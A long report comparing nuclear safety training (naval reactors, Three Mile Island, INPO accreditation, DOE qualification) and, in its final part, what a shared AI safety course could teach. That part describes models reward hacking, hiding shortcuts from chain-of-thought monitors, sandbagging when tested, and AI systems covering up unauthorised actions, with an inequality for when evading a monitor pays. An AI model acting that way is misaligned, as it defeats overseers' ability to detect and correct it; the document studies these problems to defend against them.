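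The reactor's shutdown mattered because a submarine heavy with water can still drive itself upwards if it has power. After a sudden shutdown, a reactor plant holds enough heat to make steam for a short time, but using that steam cools the water in the reactor, which strains the metal and makes the core more reactive. The standard procedure was therefore to shut the main steam valves and save the heat for a restart, which took several minutes. This protected the plant in ordinary conditions, but on a flooding submarine close to its maximum depth, it removed propulsion when the crew most needed it.

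Nobody knows what the operators did, but they may have followed their training exactly. Rickover maintained that the procedures were for normal conditions and did not prevent a crew from doing whatever was necessary to save the ship. That principle is reasonable, but to act on it a watch officer must abandon in seconds a rule the programme has drilled into him for a year. After the accident, Naval Reactors shortened the restart and changed the procedure so crews could keep using steam for propulsion in an emergency. Operators have practised the faster recovery ever since. The change suggests that the earlier training had prepared people well to protect the reactor but less well to protect the ship.

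Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustics expert who testified at the inquiry, later argued from underwater recordings that the accident began when an electrical failure stopped the reactor's cooling pumps, before any major flooding. If Rule is right, the shutdown and the slow restart mattered even more than the court believed.

*Thresher* also provides a comparison within a single ship. Naval Reactors required welded joints in the reactor's main piping. Elsewhere in the ship, outside Rickover's authority, many seawater pipes had joints sealed with a silver alloy. Before *Thresher* sailed, the shipyard tested a sample of these joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard. The same yard worked on both systems, so the different rules for making and inspecting joints probably mattered more than the workers' general skill.

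The Navy's main response was SUBSAFE, a programme of certified materials, recorded work and audits for every system that keeps seawater out or helps a submarine to surface. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, in 1968, which was not fully SUBSAFE-certified. SUBSAFE involves training, but inspectors must also see proof that the work meets the standard, no matter how well qualified the worker is.

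### Cheating and false records

In February 2014 the Navy announced that sailors at its nuclear training site in Charleston had cheated on an exam. The sailors were qualifying as engineering watch supervisors, who oversee a shift at a training reactor and help teach students. Another sailor had reported the cheating after being offered the answers. The Navy first thought 20 to 30 people were involved. By August it had implicated 78 and found that the cheating went back at least seven years. It was discharging 34 sailors, and ten more were under criminal investigation. Admiral John Richardson, then the director of Naval Reactors, tightened exam security.

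There had been earlier cases at sea. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors aboard the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry for weeks and invented entries in the records. It removed the commanding officer, punished six others, and said the reactor was undamaged. In 2010 it removed the commander of another submarine, *Memphis*, after an investigation implicated about a tenth of the crew in sharing examination answers.

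All three cases involved operators, and no public evidence connects them with the Bettis school. But the cases weaken a simple version of the claim that training produced the safety record. For at least seven years, some of the people who supervised and taught at a training reactor had passed their tests by cheating, and no reactor accident followed. Perhaps they knew the subject well enough anyway, or stable reactors and competent colleagues made up for what they did not know. Either way, the examination contributed less to safety in those years than the Navy had assumed.

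The cases also show why a certificate is a poor measure of training. Sailors under pressure to qualify had a strong reason to treat the examination as something to get past, and the programme's auditors missed the cheating until a sailor reported it. The programme's insistence on personal responsibility may have contributed to that sailor's honesty, but nobody knows how many others received the same offer and kept quiet.

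### What evidence would settle the question?

Accident counts cannot show whether the training caused the safety record. If a serious accident happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the Navy's 97 reactors would have one about every hundred years, too few to judge a six-month course by. A useful study would have to look at smaller, more frequent mistakes.

Naval Reactors has decades of reports on such mistakes. Reviewers with security clearances could reclassify them using one definition and link each mistake to the training of the people who designed, approved or carried out the work. If errors rose after the office shortened a course but stayed level among groups whose training had not changed, the change would be a likely cause. The comparison is essential because new designs and larger budgets affect everyone at about the same time.

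The Bettis school would be easier to test directly. Researchers could write realistic design proposals, some with hidden faults, such as two changes that are safe separately but dangerous together. They could randomly assign new recruits to an earlier or later class, and have both groups review the proposals after the earlier class had graduated but before the later one had started. If untrained recruits caught 60 percent of the faults and graduates caught 80 percent, a study with one proposal per engineer would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At a plausible intake of 40 to 75 engineers a year, this would take two to four years, or less if each engineer reviewed several proposals.

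Such a test would compare recruits who took the course with recruits who did not, but the second group would presumably have spent those six months learning at headquarters. A fairer test would give them that time at headquarters before comparing the two groups. The researchers would also have to follow both groups into their jobs to see who still objected to a faulty proposal when their answer was holding up a ship.

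## What happened when civilian nuclear power and the Department of Energy adopted common training?

Commercial power companies created common training standards after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Department of Energy did the same for the officials who oversee its weapons sites after a safety board criticised their technical ability in 1993. Both could study the Navy's example, but neither opened a school like the one at Bettis.

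### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, used pressurised-water reactors. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding one reactor's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling loop, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

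The operators made the leak worse by following their training, which had taught them never to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the loop, fill completely with water. Steam forming elsewhere in the loop was pushing water into the tank. When the gauge showed the level rising, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that the operators' training had been greatly deficient. The training may have been adequate for normal operation, but it included too little on serious accidents. Candidates for an operator's licence could fail the emergency procedures section of the examination and still pass on their average mark.

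A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers at the company that supplied both reactors had urged clearer instructions for operators, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. Nobody was responsible for passing lessons from one power company to another, so a better course at one plant would not have solved the problem. Kemeny's commission called for accredited training institutions, strict federal standards, and an industry that would also set and enforce its own standards.

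### Rickover's advice

Rickover met the commission in July 1979. According to Duncan, he warned it to take great care in applying specific naval methods to civilian plants. He also thought better-trained operators would be only part of the remedy. Managers, designers, builders and inspectors had to understand reactors too, and designers had to assume that even well-trained operators make mistakes. Still, training took up 88 of the 111 typed pages in the statement about his own programme that he gave a House subcommittee that May.

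In August Rickover spent six hours with executives from power companies. He told them about a course he had once set up for Westinghouse officials, including the chairman of the board. It met every Monday night for twenty weeks. Senior managers could not master the details, but they could learn enough to sense when they needed advice. The executives were most interested in the representative he kept at the Shippingport power station, who had authority to shut it down. One disliked giving an outsider so much power. Rickover replied that his representative had used that authority only twice since 1957.

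Rickover wanted the companies to create an independent technical organisation that would advise them and enforce standards for training and operation. He did not want it to work by consensus or settle for the lowest standard everyone could accept. He did not recommend a government school, and in December he told Carter that the companies, not the government, should set up the organisation that would impose this discipline. Duncan observes that the proposal closely resembled Naval Reactors' relations with its laboratories and shipyards. But Naval Reactors was its contractors' customer, whereas the new body would depend on getting its money and directors from the companies it judged.

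### How the industry kept control of its training

That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation based in Atlanta whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. They were already planning it by October, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote in a report that INPO would accredit training. INPO's first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*.

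INPO's accrediting board held its first formal meeting in August 1983 and approved five programmes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. By then the companies were trying to act before the government did. A law of January 1983 had given the NRC twelve months to issue regulations or guidance on training, according to *Training and Qualification*, an NRC staff history. In February 1984 the NRC's staff proposed a fairly permissive rule, under which each company would work out what its jobs required and the NRC would judge the resulting programmes.

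The industry opposed even that. Wilkinson told the commissioners that a rule would halt most of the accreditation effort. An official from another industry group argued that companies would settle for the legal minimum. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky was unimpressed. In a dispute that June over how much experience operators should have on each shift, he wrote that the industry could not yet police its own members.

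In January 1985 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a National Academy for Nuclear Safety to train civilian plant staff. It was the closest the United States came to a government school for the whole industry. Two months later the NRC largely sided with the industry, endorsing INPO's accreditation and promising not to impose new training rules for two years if the companies kept their commitments. In September INPO opened its own National Academy for Nuclear Training. The name and timing suggest that the industry wanted to make Moynihan's academy unnecessary, although the NRC's history does not connect the two.

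Within five months INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Zack Pate, who had succeeded Wilkinson, promised to name any company that missed its deadlines and predicted that it would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

The consumer group Public Citizen argued in court that endorsing a voluntary scheme did not satisfy the 1983 law. In April 1990 a federal appeals court agreed, ruling that the NRC had to set mandatory requirements. The agency's staff drafted a detailed rule, but the commissioners unanimously rejected it because it might disrupt training programmes they considered highly successful. They asked instead for a rule that covered the same jobs and used the same method as the industry's accreditation.

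The result, known as 10 CFR 50.120, appeared in April 1993 and bound existing plants from that November. It requires every company with a licence to operate a nuclear power plant to maintain a training programme based on a "systems approach to training". According to NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, the notice announcing the rule, these programmes must produce people who can run and maintain the plant safely in all modes of operation. The rule covers nine groups:

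- operators who work outside the control room and need no licence
- shift supervisors
- shift technical advisers
- instrument and control technicians
- electrical maintenance staff
- mechanical maintenance staff
- radiation protection technicians
- chemistry technicians
- engineering support staff.

A separate regulation applies the same approach to licensed control-room operators. Neither regulation requires accreditation, but the NRC accepts it as a way to comply. Ten years after Congress asked for action, the government had made the industry's method compulsory but still let the industry run it.

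### An accreditation, step by step

Accreditation starts with an analysis of each job. Trainers preparing a course for control-room operators, for example, list the job's tasks and rate each for difficulty, importance and frequency. Reading a gauge is easy and operators do it all day, so it needs little formal teaching. Recognising a stuck-open relief valve is difficult, rare and critical, so operators must learn it early and practise it regularly.

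The trainers next write an objective they can test. For example, an operator who sees falling pressure and a rising water level in the pressuriser must identify the leak and shut the backup valve within a set time. The trainers build lessons and a simulator exercise around that objective, test every trainee, later check how operators perform on shift, and revise the course if they struggle. Two plants with different equipment may therefore teach different lessons, but accreditation requires both to use the same method to decide what to teach and check whether it worked.

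The plant then measures its programmes against INPO's objectives and criteria and writes a report on its own weaknesses. In the procedure NRC staff recorded in the 1980s, INPO chose a team manager and recruited evaluators from other plants, who read the relevant parts of this report. They also received the plant's official reports of abnormal events from the previous six months, which could reveal mistakes that the company had not traced to training. The team arrived on a Sunday evening and started work the next morning.

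The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which the industry describes as independent, makes the final decision, not the visiting team. According to Johnson's *INPO Engagement in Operator Training* (2012), the NRC nominates one of the board's members and sends observers to its meetings. The board can grant or renew accreditation, put a programme on probation for a set period, or withdraw accreditation.

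A plant can be put on probation without having broken the law, because INPO judges programmes against a "standard of excellence" higher than the legal minimum. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026), the agency's staff read INPO's report after a programme goes on probation and decide whether the problems affect safety. If the board withdrew accreditation, the company would have to show the NRC by other means that it still complied with the rule. As of January 2026, the board had never withdrawn accreditation. Probation may always have been enough to make companies improve, but the board may also be reluctant to use its heaviest penalty.

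Johnson, who directed accreditation at INPO, says that renewal comes every four years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, gives an interval of two years. Both may be right, because at plants with twelve programmes a team typically reviewed six at a time, according to a notice from USA, an alliance of companies that run nuclear plants. Such a plant would have a visit every two years, although each programme came up for renewal every four.

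The process has become lighter. In 2020 INPO excused some plants from writing the self-evaluation report and let them meet the board remotely. Miller (2023), in an NRC summary of that year's training meeting with INPO, reports that INPO planned to switch in July from a single team visit to continuous monitoring and more site visits. The board would still make the decision. Frequent contact may help evaluators catch a declining programme sooner, but it could also make them more familiar with the people they judge.

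A plant starting its training from nothing still has a lot of work to do. Palisades in Michigan closed in 2022, and its owner later decided to restart it. World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* reports that trainers delivered more than 178,000 hours of instruction on over 1,000 topics in eighteen months.

INPO also teaches some courses directly. Its online system gives many plants the same courses on subjects such as site access and radiation protection. More than 70,000 workers used it, according to Miller, and they completed about 733,000 certifications in 2022. That year INPO ran about 100 leadership courses and seminars for some 1,800 people, from first-level supervisors to company directors. These courses give the industry some common content as well as a common method, but far less than the Bettis school gives its students in six months.

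### Why the companies complied

In 1979 most American power companies sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so they had little to lose by showing one another how they trained people. The sociologist Joseph Rees later called them "hostages of each other" because an accident at one company could do great harm to the rest.

INPO used this dependence in its plant inspections, which are separate from accreditation but also examine training. Around 2010, each inspection involved about twenty people, some borrowed from other companies, and lasted five or six weeks, including two at the plant. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the industry's 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. The head of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade to the group. About 40 percent of sites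 received a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The companies had a financial reason to earn good grades, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. Their mutual insurer charged less for sites with top grades, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover. INPO also matched industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, so it could hire people whom plant managers respected. Its budget in 2010 was $99 million.

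Peer pressure did not always work without federal intervention. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on duty. The owner's responses did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. The plant kept running for more than two years, until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission describes the affair as the moment when the industry learned how much influence INPO had.

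INPO's grades stay confidential, so the public cannot tell which plants received poor ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also asked whether INPO can impartially judge the companies that pay for its work. The NRC's own inspections partly address this concern. INPO must also tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

### Did the plants improve?

Pate (2015), in a letter about Rickover's influence, recalls that foreign experts often derided American plants in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the plants were among the world's worst performers. By 2015 he considered them among the best. Pate ran INPO during much of this change and had reason to see it favourably, but measured performance also improved greatly. American reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at continuous full power in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and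 88 percent in 2000. The oil spill commission also reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns.

Output is only an indirect measure of safety. A plant that seldom breaks down puts less strain on its equipment and crew, but a company can also raise output by postponing repairs. Most of the improvement in output came after 1990, by which time INPO had accredited training programmes across the industry. Better training may have taken years to show results, or other changes may have mattered more.

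Many other changes overlapped with accreditation, and no comparable group of plants remained unaccredited. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered improvements to instruments, control rooms and emergency procedures, and companies built simulators that copied their own control rooms. In the 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, so owners lost more money when a reactor stood idle. Larger operators bought plants from smaller ones, and some weak plants closed.

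More recent figures show few problems with training, but they do not show what accreditation contributes. NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023) counts 35 inspection findings that staff linked to poor training or lost knowledge, just under 2 percent of the 1,912 findings from 2018 to 2022. All 35 had very low safety significance. Inspectors choose the label that best explains each finding, so a mistake they attribute to poor procedures or weak supervision may also have involved training.

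Training also did little to prevent the worst scare of the following decades. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Employees had seen signs of the leak for years, and the owner had persuaded the NRC to accept a later shutdown for inspection than the agency wanted. As before the *Challenger* launch, people had grown used to a warning sign and had a schedule to keep.

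Many people in the industry had also already been through the Navy's training, an advantage other industries might lack. According to Pate, 65 veterans of Rickover's programme worked at INPO around 1990, including nine of its top eleven executives. At some plants, more than half the control-room operators came from the nuclear Navy. Two retired admirals from the programme chaired the NRC in succession from 1986 to 1991. The inspectors, many of the people they inspected and the heads of the federal regulator therefore already agreed on much of what good operation looked like. Some of the improvement that seems to come from accreditation may be due to the arrival of Navy veterans, who probably also made accreditation easier to introduce.

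### The Department of Energy's overseers

Contractors ran the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, as they ran Bettis and Knolls, but the federal officials supervising them often knew much less than Naval Reactors' engineers did. In June 1993 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department, addressed this problem in Recommendation 93-3. The Board considered the difficulty of attracting and keeping technically qualified staff the most important safety problem at the sites. It asked the department to make recruiting such people an agency-wide goal, seek special hiring powers, and improve their training.

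The department responded with its Technical Qualification Program for federal employees whose work affects nuclear safety. It has three layers. A general standard covers basics such as radiation protection and the department's safety rules. A second standard covers the employee's specialty, such as fire protection or nuclear safety analysis, and the third covers the employee's particular office and its facilities. Employees work through a list of required knowledge and skills, and senior colleagues sign off each item after an examination, an interview or a demonstration on site. Employees may also claim credit for what they learned in earlier degrees or jobs.

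This gives offices in different states a common definition of competence without sending everyone to one school. It also leaves much of the judgement to local managers, who may need to fill a vacancy quickly. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, new engineers all take the same course, and a supervisor cannot excuse one from heat transfer on the basis of an old university transcript.

Progress was slow. In 1996 Crawford, by then a Board member, was still writing about the department's "technical personnel problem". The department revised its plan in 1998 and created a panel of senior managers to look after technical ability across its offices. The Board closed the recommendation the following year. In 2004, after the loss of *Columbia* and the damage at Davis-Besse, the Board issued Recommendation 2004-1, which asked the department to delegate authority over nuclear safety only to people with the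 technical ability and experience to oversee the work. Eleven years after its first recommendation, the Board evidently did not think a qualification programme had guaranteed this.

The department also loses a qualification when its holder leaves. In February 2025 it dismissed recently hired employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons sites. News reports put the number at around 300, while the department said it was fewer than 50. The department recalled most of them within days, but the episode shows how easily a government can lose the staff this form of oversight depends on. Such cuts fall first on the newest staff, who are the least likely to have finished qualifying.

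The department also tried accreditation for its contractors. DOE's *Accreditation Review Team Evaluation*, part of a 1994 standard, describes visiting teams of department staff and peers from other sites. The procedure closely resembled INPO's but usefully had contractors evaluate themselves twice, first to find their weaknesses and again after carrying out a plan to correct them. Accreditation lasted four years, with a progress report halfway through, and DOE's board could impose up to 120 days of probation. The standard describes how the scheme should work but contains no evidence of whether it made the sites safer.

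### Comparing the three designs

| | Bettis school | Accredited company training | Energy Department qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Mainly government engineers | Power companies' own staff | Government overseers |
| Who teaches | The contractor laboratory | Each company, with some INPO courses | Various courses, local offices and the employee's own study |
| What is common | The course itself | The method, criteria and accrediting board | Written lists of knowledge and skills |
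| Main pressure | Naval Reactors' control over its staff and contractors | Other companies, the insurer and the NRC | The department's own orders and a board that can only advise |

Accreditation is the only one of the three that clearly produced a common standard across many separate employers. By 2023 every operating nuclear power plant in the United States had accredited training. The industry reached that point because companies feared another accident and a federal takeover of their training, and because those that lagged behind faced pressure from their peers, their insurer and a regulator that could close a plant. The government supplied part of this pressure but left the work to the industry. Wilkinson had warned that a federal rule would stop the companies from aiming high, but INPO's standard was already established by the time the rule arrived, and the rule supported it.

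The Bettis school probably gives its students more knowledge in common, but most of them work for a single employer. The school influences companies through its graduates' decisions, which the companies have to heed because Naval Reactors is their customer. The NRC licenses power plants but does not buy them, so a similar school for NRC staff would have given the staff less influence over the companies' engineering.

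The department's programme set a common standard for government offices only. It does not train contractors' engineers, so its results depend on whether a well-qualified official who notices that they are poorly trained has the authority to make the contractor respond. The Board that started the programme could require the Secretary of Energy to answer in public, but it could not close a site or refuse to insure one.

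Accreditation also works best for jobs that are similar across many employers and can be described in advance. An electrician does much the same work at one large power station as at another. But a design engineer's most important task may be to notice a danger nobody has listed, so the Bettis school starts from physics and engineering instead of a list of duties.

New kinds of reactor have already shown this limit. The NRC's newer licensing rules, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also require a systems approach to training for these reactors. But INPO had not yet developed an accreditation programme for advanced reactors when the NRC issued a draft of its *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* in July 2026. Some of these plants may be small enough to combine jobs that a large station keeps separate. Until the industry agrees on what staff at these plants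 should know, the NRC will have to review each company's training itself.

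## What could a common safety course for AI laboratories teach?

A common course needs enough agreed knowledge to fill it. The Bettis school can teach reactor design because the same equations govern every pressurised-water reactor, and engineers have checked them against decades of measurements. Frontier AI laboratories have nothing comparable for predicting whether a model will behave safely. They have sound practices from other fields and some experimental findings that seem to hold, but they still disagree about a great deal.

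### What AI engineers have instead of reactor equations

Engineers train a frontier model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program. A grader gives each attempt a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more common.

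The first stage has fairly good equations, called "scaling laws", that relate a model's average error in predicting text to its size and the amount of training data. Companies use them to plan expensive training runs. But the average error does not show whether a model will cheat on a programming test, just as a reactor core's average temperature does not show its hottest spot.

Reinforcement learning has rougher tools. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an AI agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and pays a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In simple form, breaking the rule pays when:

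extra chance of success × reward for success > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose an agent gains one point for success and loses one point if it is caught breaking a rule, and that breaking the rule raises its chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. Breaking the rule then earns more points on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than 30 percent of violations. If the monitor catches 40 percent, the agent scores higher by obeying. But if the agent gets better at evading the monitor during training and the figure drops to 20 percent, it scores higher by breaking the rule, even though the reward and penalty are the same. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe.

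Like the delayed-neutron formula, this inequality has a threshold that an engineer should stay well away from. But the chance of being caught depends on the model, the monitor and the training itself, unlike the share of delayed neutrons, which is a fixed, measurable property of uranium. The inequality also shows only which behaviour the reward favours, and real training may not produce that behaviour.

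Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so rival laboratories may come to share the method. They tested it on several models and training set-ups but note that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. AI researchers were still proposing basic quantities for their field in December 2026, whereas reactor engineers had agreed on theirs before the Oak Ridge school opened in 1950.

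### Practices a course could teach now

Information security is the most settled subject a common course could teach. Its central rule, that each user and program should have only the access it needs, is about fifty years old. AI laboratories need it to prevent theft of their models and, increasingly, to stop the models from harming other people. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A course could teach engineers precautions that help whatever the cause of such misbehaviour, such as keeping test environments off the open internet, giving an agent temporary passwords that work for one task, and storing logs where the agent cannot alter them.

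The statistics of testing are equally settled, though people often ignore them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents take a shortcut to a high score instead of doing a task as intended. According to Developpez.com's *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took shortcuts in 62.8 percent of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent, the highest and lowest rates among 20 models.

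Suppose each model had 250 trials. GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated twice, and its true cheating rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 2.9 percent. The gap between the two models is far too large to be luck, but the test could not distinguish a model that cheats once in 500 attempts from one that cheats once in 40. Even a model that never cheated in 250 trials could have a true rate of about 1.2 percent, which is 12,000 cheats per million uses. If the trials were 25 tasks repeated ten times each, the uncertainty could be much larger.

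Students would also have to learn that statistics cannot fix every flaw in a test. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and repeating the test will not reveal this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as a separate subject.

A common course could teach engineers to report incidents, including near misses, by preserving the evidence and recording what happened before they explain it. Airlines and power companies routinely share accounts of near misses so that a warning known to one company can help others, which did not happen before Three Mile Island. AI laboratories have begun to publish material that the course could use. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, and a separate assessment of recent cybersecurity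 incidents. Because Anthropic wrote both documents about its own models, students should also practise questioning a company's account of itself.

These three subjects could fill several weeks, and engineers from rival laboratories could study them together without revealing much about their models. But engineers could not learn from them how to train a model that behaves well in the first place.

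### A teaching case from Google

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can check it for cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that an older model, GPT-4o, could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on coding tasks. This worked far better than examining only o3-mini's actions and answers. Developers may be tempted also to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

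*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full report. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, so someone who watched only those words would have thought the penalty was working.

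The solutions themselves pointed the other way. Features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. At the beginning, the model took 11.2 percent of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end the figure was 36.4 percent. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 100 at the start became about 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
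| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10 percent. The 61 percent drop was in the wording rather than the number of shortcuts. A careful reader will still notice a shortcut that a model mentions once instead of five times or describes in milder terms. The table also shows that a perfect reader of the reasoning could have caught 88.8 percent of the shortcuts at the start, but only 63.6 percent at the end.

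An instructor could first give students only the 61 percent figure and ask whether to continue the training. Students would get the other measurements only if they asked for them. They could then search the training software for the fault that gave the grader access to the reasoning.

### How much can one training run support?

A course could use this case to teach engineers never to let a reward or penalty depend on text they rely on to detect misbehaviour. An engineer can check for a violation before training starts by inserting a sentence such as "I will fake the test result" into the model's reasoning, leaving the answer unchanged, and seeing whether the score changes. If it does, the score depends on the reasoning, which breaks the rule.

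Google's run is fairly weak evidence for the rule by itself, because it was a single small run that Google analysed after the fact rather than designed as an experiment. The 26 percent rise may have little to do with the penalty, since models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on. However, the penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less in its reasoning, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. One pair of runs still cannot rule out chance or some other difference between them.

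Other laboratories' work also supports the rule. In OpenAI's experiment, light training pressure against suspicious reasoning made agents more capable and better behaved, but under enough pressure they learned to hide their intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, turned that result into an absolute rule that developers should train a model on its final output, and never on its methods or on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour.

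*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower rule, based on whether a model can earn one reward for its final answer and another for its written reasoning while describing what it is really doing. A model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still announce, in capitals, that it is about to cheat, but a model rewarded both for passing tests by any means and for never mentioning cheating cannot earn both rewards if it is candid. The researchers predicted that reasoning would become harder to monitor only when the two rewards conflict in this way.

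They tested this on two tasks. In one, a model had to put a hidden weakness into a program. In the other, it had to keep track of a series of coin flips, and a penalty for length pushed it towards abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. Reasoning became much harder to monitor when the rewards conflicted, and stayed readable when they did not. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage. Training against lie detectors has had similarly mixed results. It can make models more honest if the detector is accurate and the training keeps them close to their original behaviour, but otherwise they may learn to evade the detector.

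The absolute rule therefore goes further than the evidence, but it may still be the better one to teach to most engineers. The narrower rule requires someone to notice the conflict in advance, which they cannot do if they do not know they are applying a penalty. A strict default, like the naval principle on proven materials, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an exception. Specialists who design training could learn both rules and the experiments behind them.

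### What is not yet ready to be a main defence

Even a laboratory that follows the rule perfectly may lose the ability to read its models' reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A course that taught engineers to rely on written reasoning would teach them a method that works less well on newer models.

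The main alternative is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them through many layers. Researchers try to work out what the activations represent, and some tools now translate them into ordinary words. Such a tool might reveal that a model has recognised that it is being tested, even if its output never mentions this.

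Anthropic already uses these tools in some of its working monitors, but Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A course should teach this limit along with the tools. In Google's run, for example, a tool that caught half the silent shortcuts would have raised the best possible detection rate at the end of training from 63.6 to about 82 percent, which would be useful but still too low for a laboratory to drop its other precautions.

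### Matters on which experts disagree

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability can achieve. A 2025 review of the field estimated, on its *Reverse engineering* page, that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers were trying to work out models' internal mechanisms. It also listed several critiques, including "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with more direct uses. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Both teams still value interpretability, but neither now treats a complete account of a model as its main goal.

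Researchers also disagree about whether current training methods can make models reliably safe. Baum argues that teaching a model good behaviour may not be enough, because an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary task training may learn to follow the rules only during safety training. Better monitors help, but Baum expects a contest between monitor and model that people might not be able to risk losing even once.

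Recent test results look more encouraging. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could mean that developers are fixing the problem with existing methods or, as Baum's argument allows, that training has taught models to avoid the kinds of cheating that tests detect. Researchers could investigate by planting opportunities to cheat that look nothing like the training tasks and checking whether the rates stay low.

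A course should not teach official answers to these questions, because they are unsettled and engineers at every laboratory would learn the same mistakes. It could instead have students argue in writing for the view they reject, as Rickover asked his staff to do, and then name an experimental result that would change their minds.

### The courses that already exist

Several organisations already teach AI safety to people who go on to work for different employers. Their courses are all voluntary, and most of the evidence on their results comes from the organisers.

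ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the closest to a taught technical course. It brings about 30 people at a time to London for four or five weeks. They build a small language model from scratch, then study interpretability, reinforcement learning and how to test models, mostly by programming in pairs. They spend the last week on a project of their own. ARENA had run six times by the end of 2025, so it had probably trained fewer than 200 people in person, but anyone can use its exercises online. Its organisers have evaluated it mainly by surveying participants about their skills and career plans.

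MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, works more like an apprenticeship. Scholars spend about ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project with an experienced mentor, and many continue for another six months or more. It had supported more than 400 people by the end of 2025. In a 2024 survey of earlier alumni, nearly 80 percent of those who replied were working on AI safety, some of them at frontier laboratories. The true share is probably lower, because people who had left the field had less reason to reply. MATS also turns away most applicants, so many of its scholars might have entered the field anyway.

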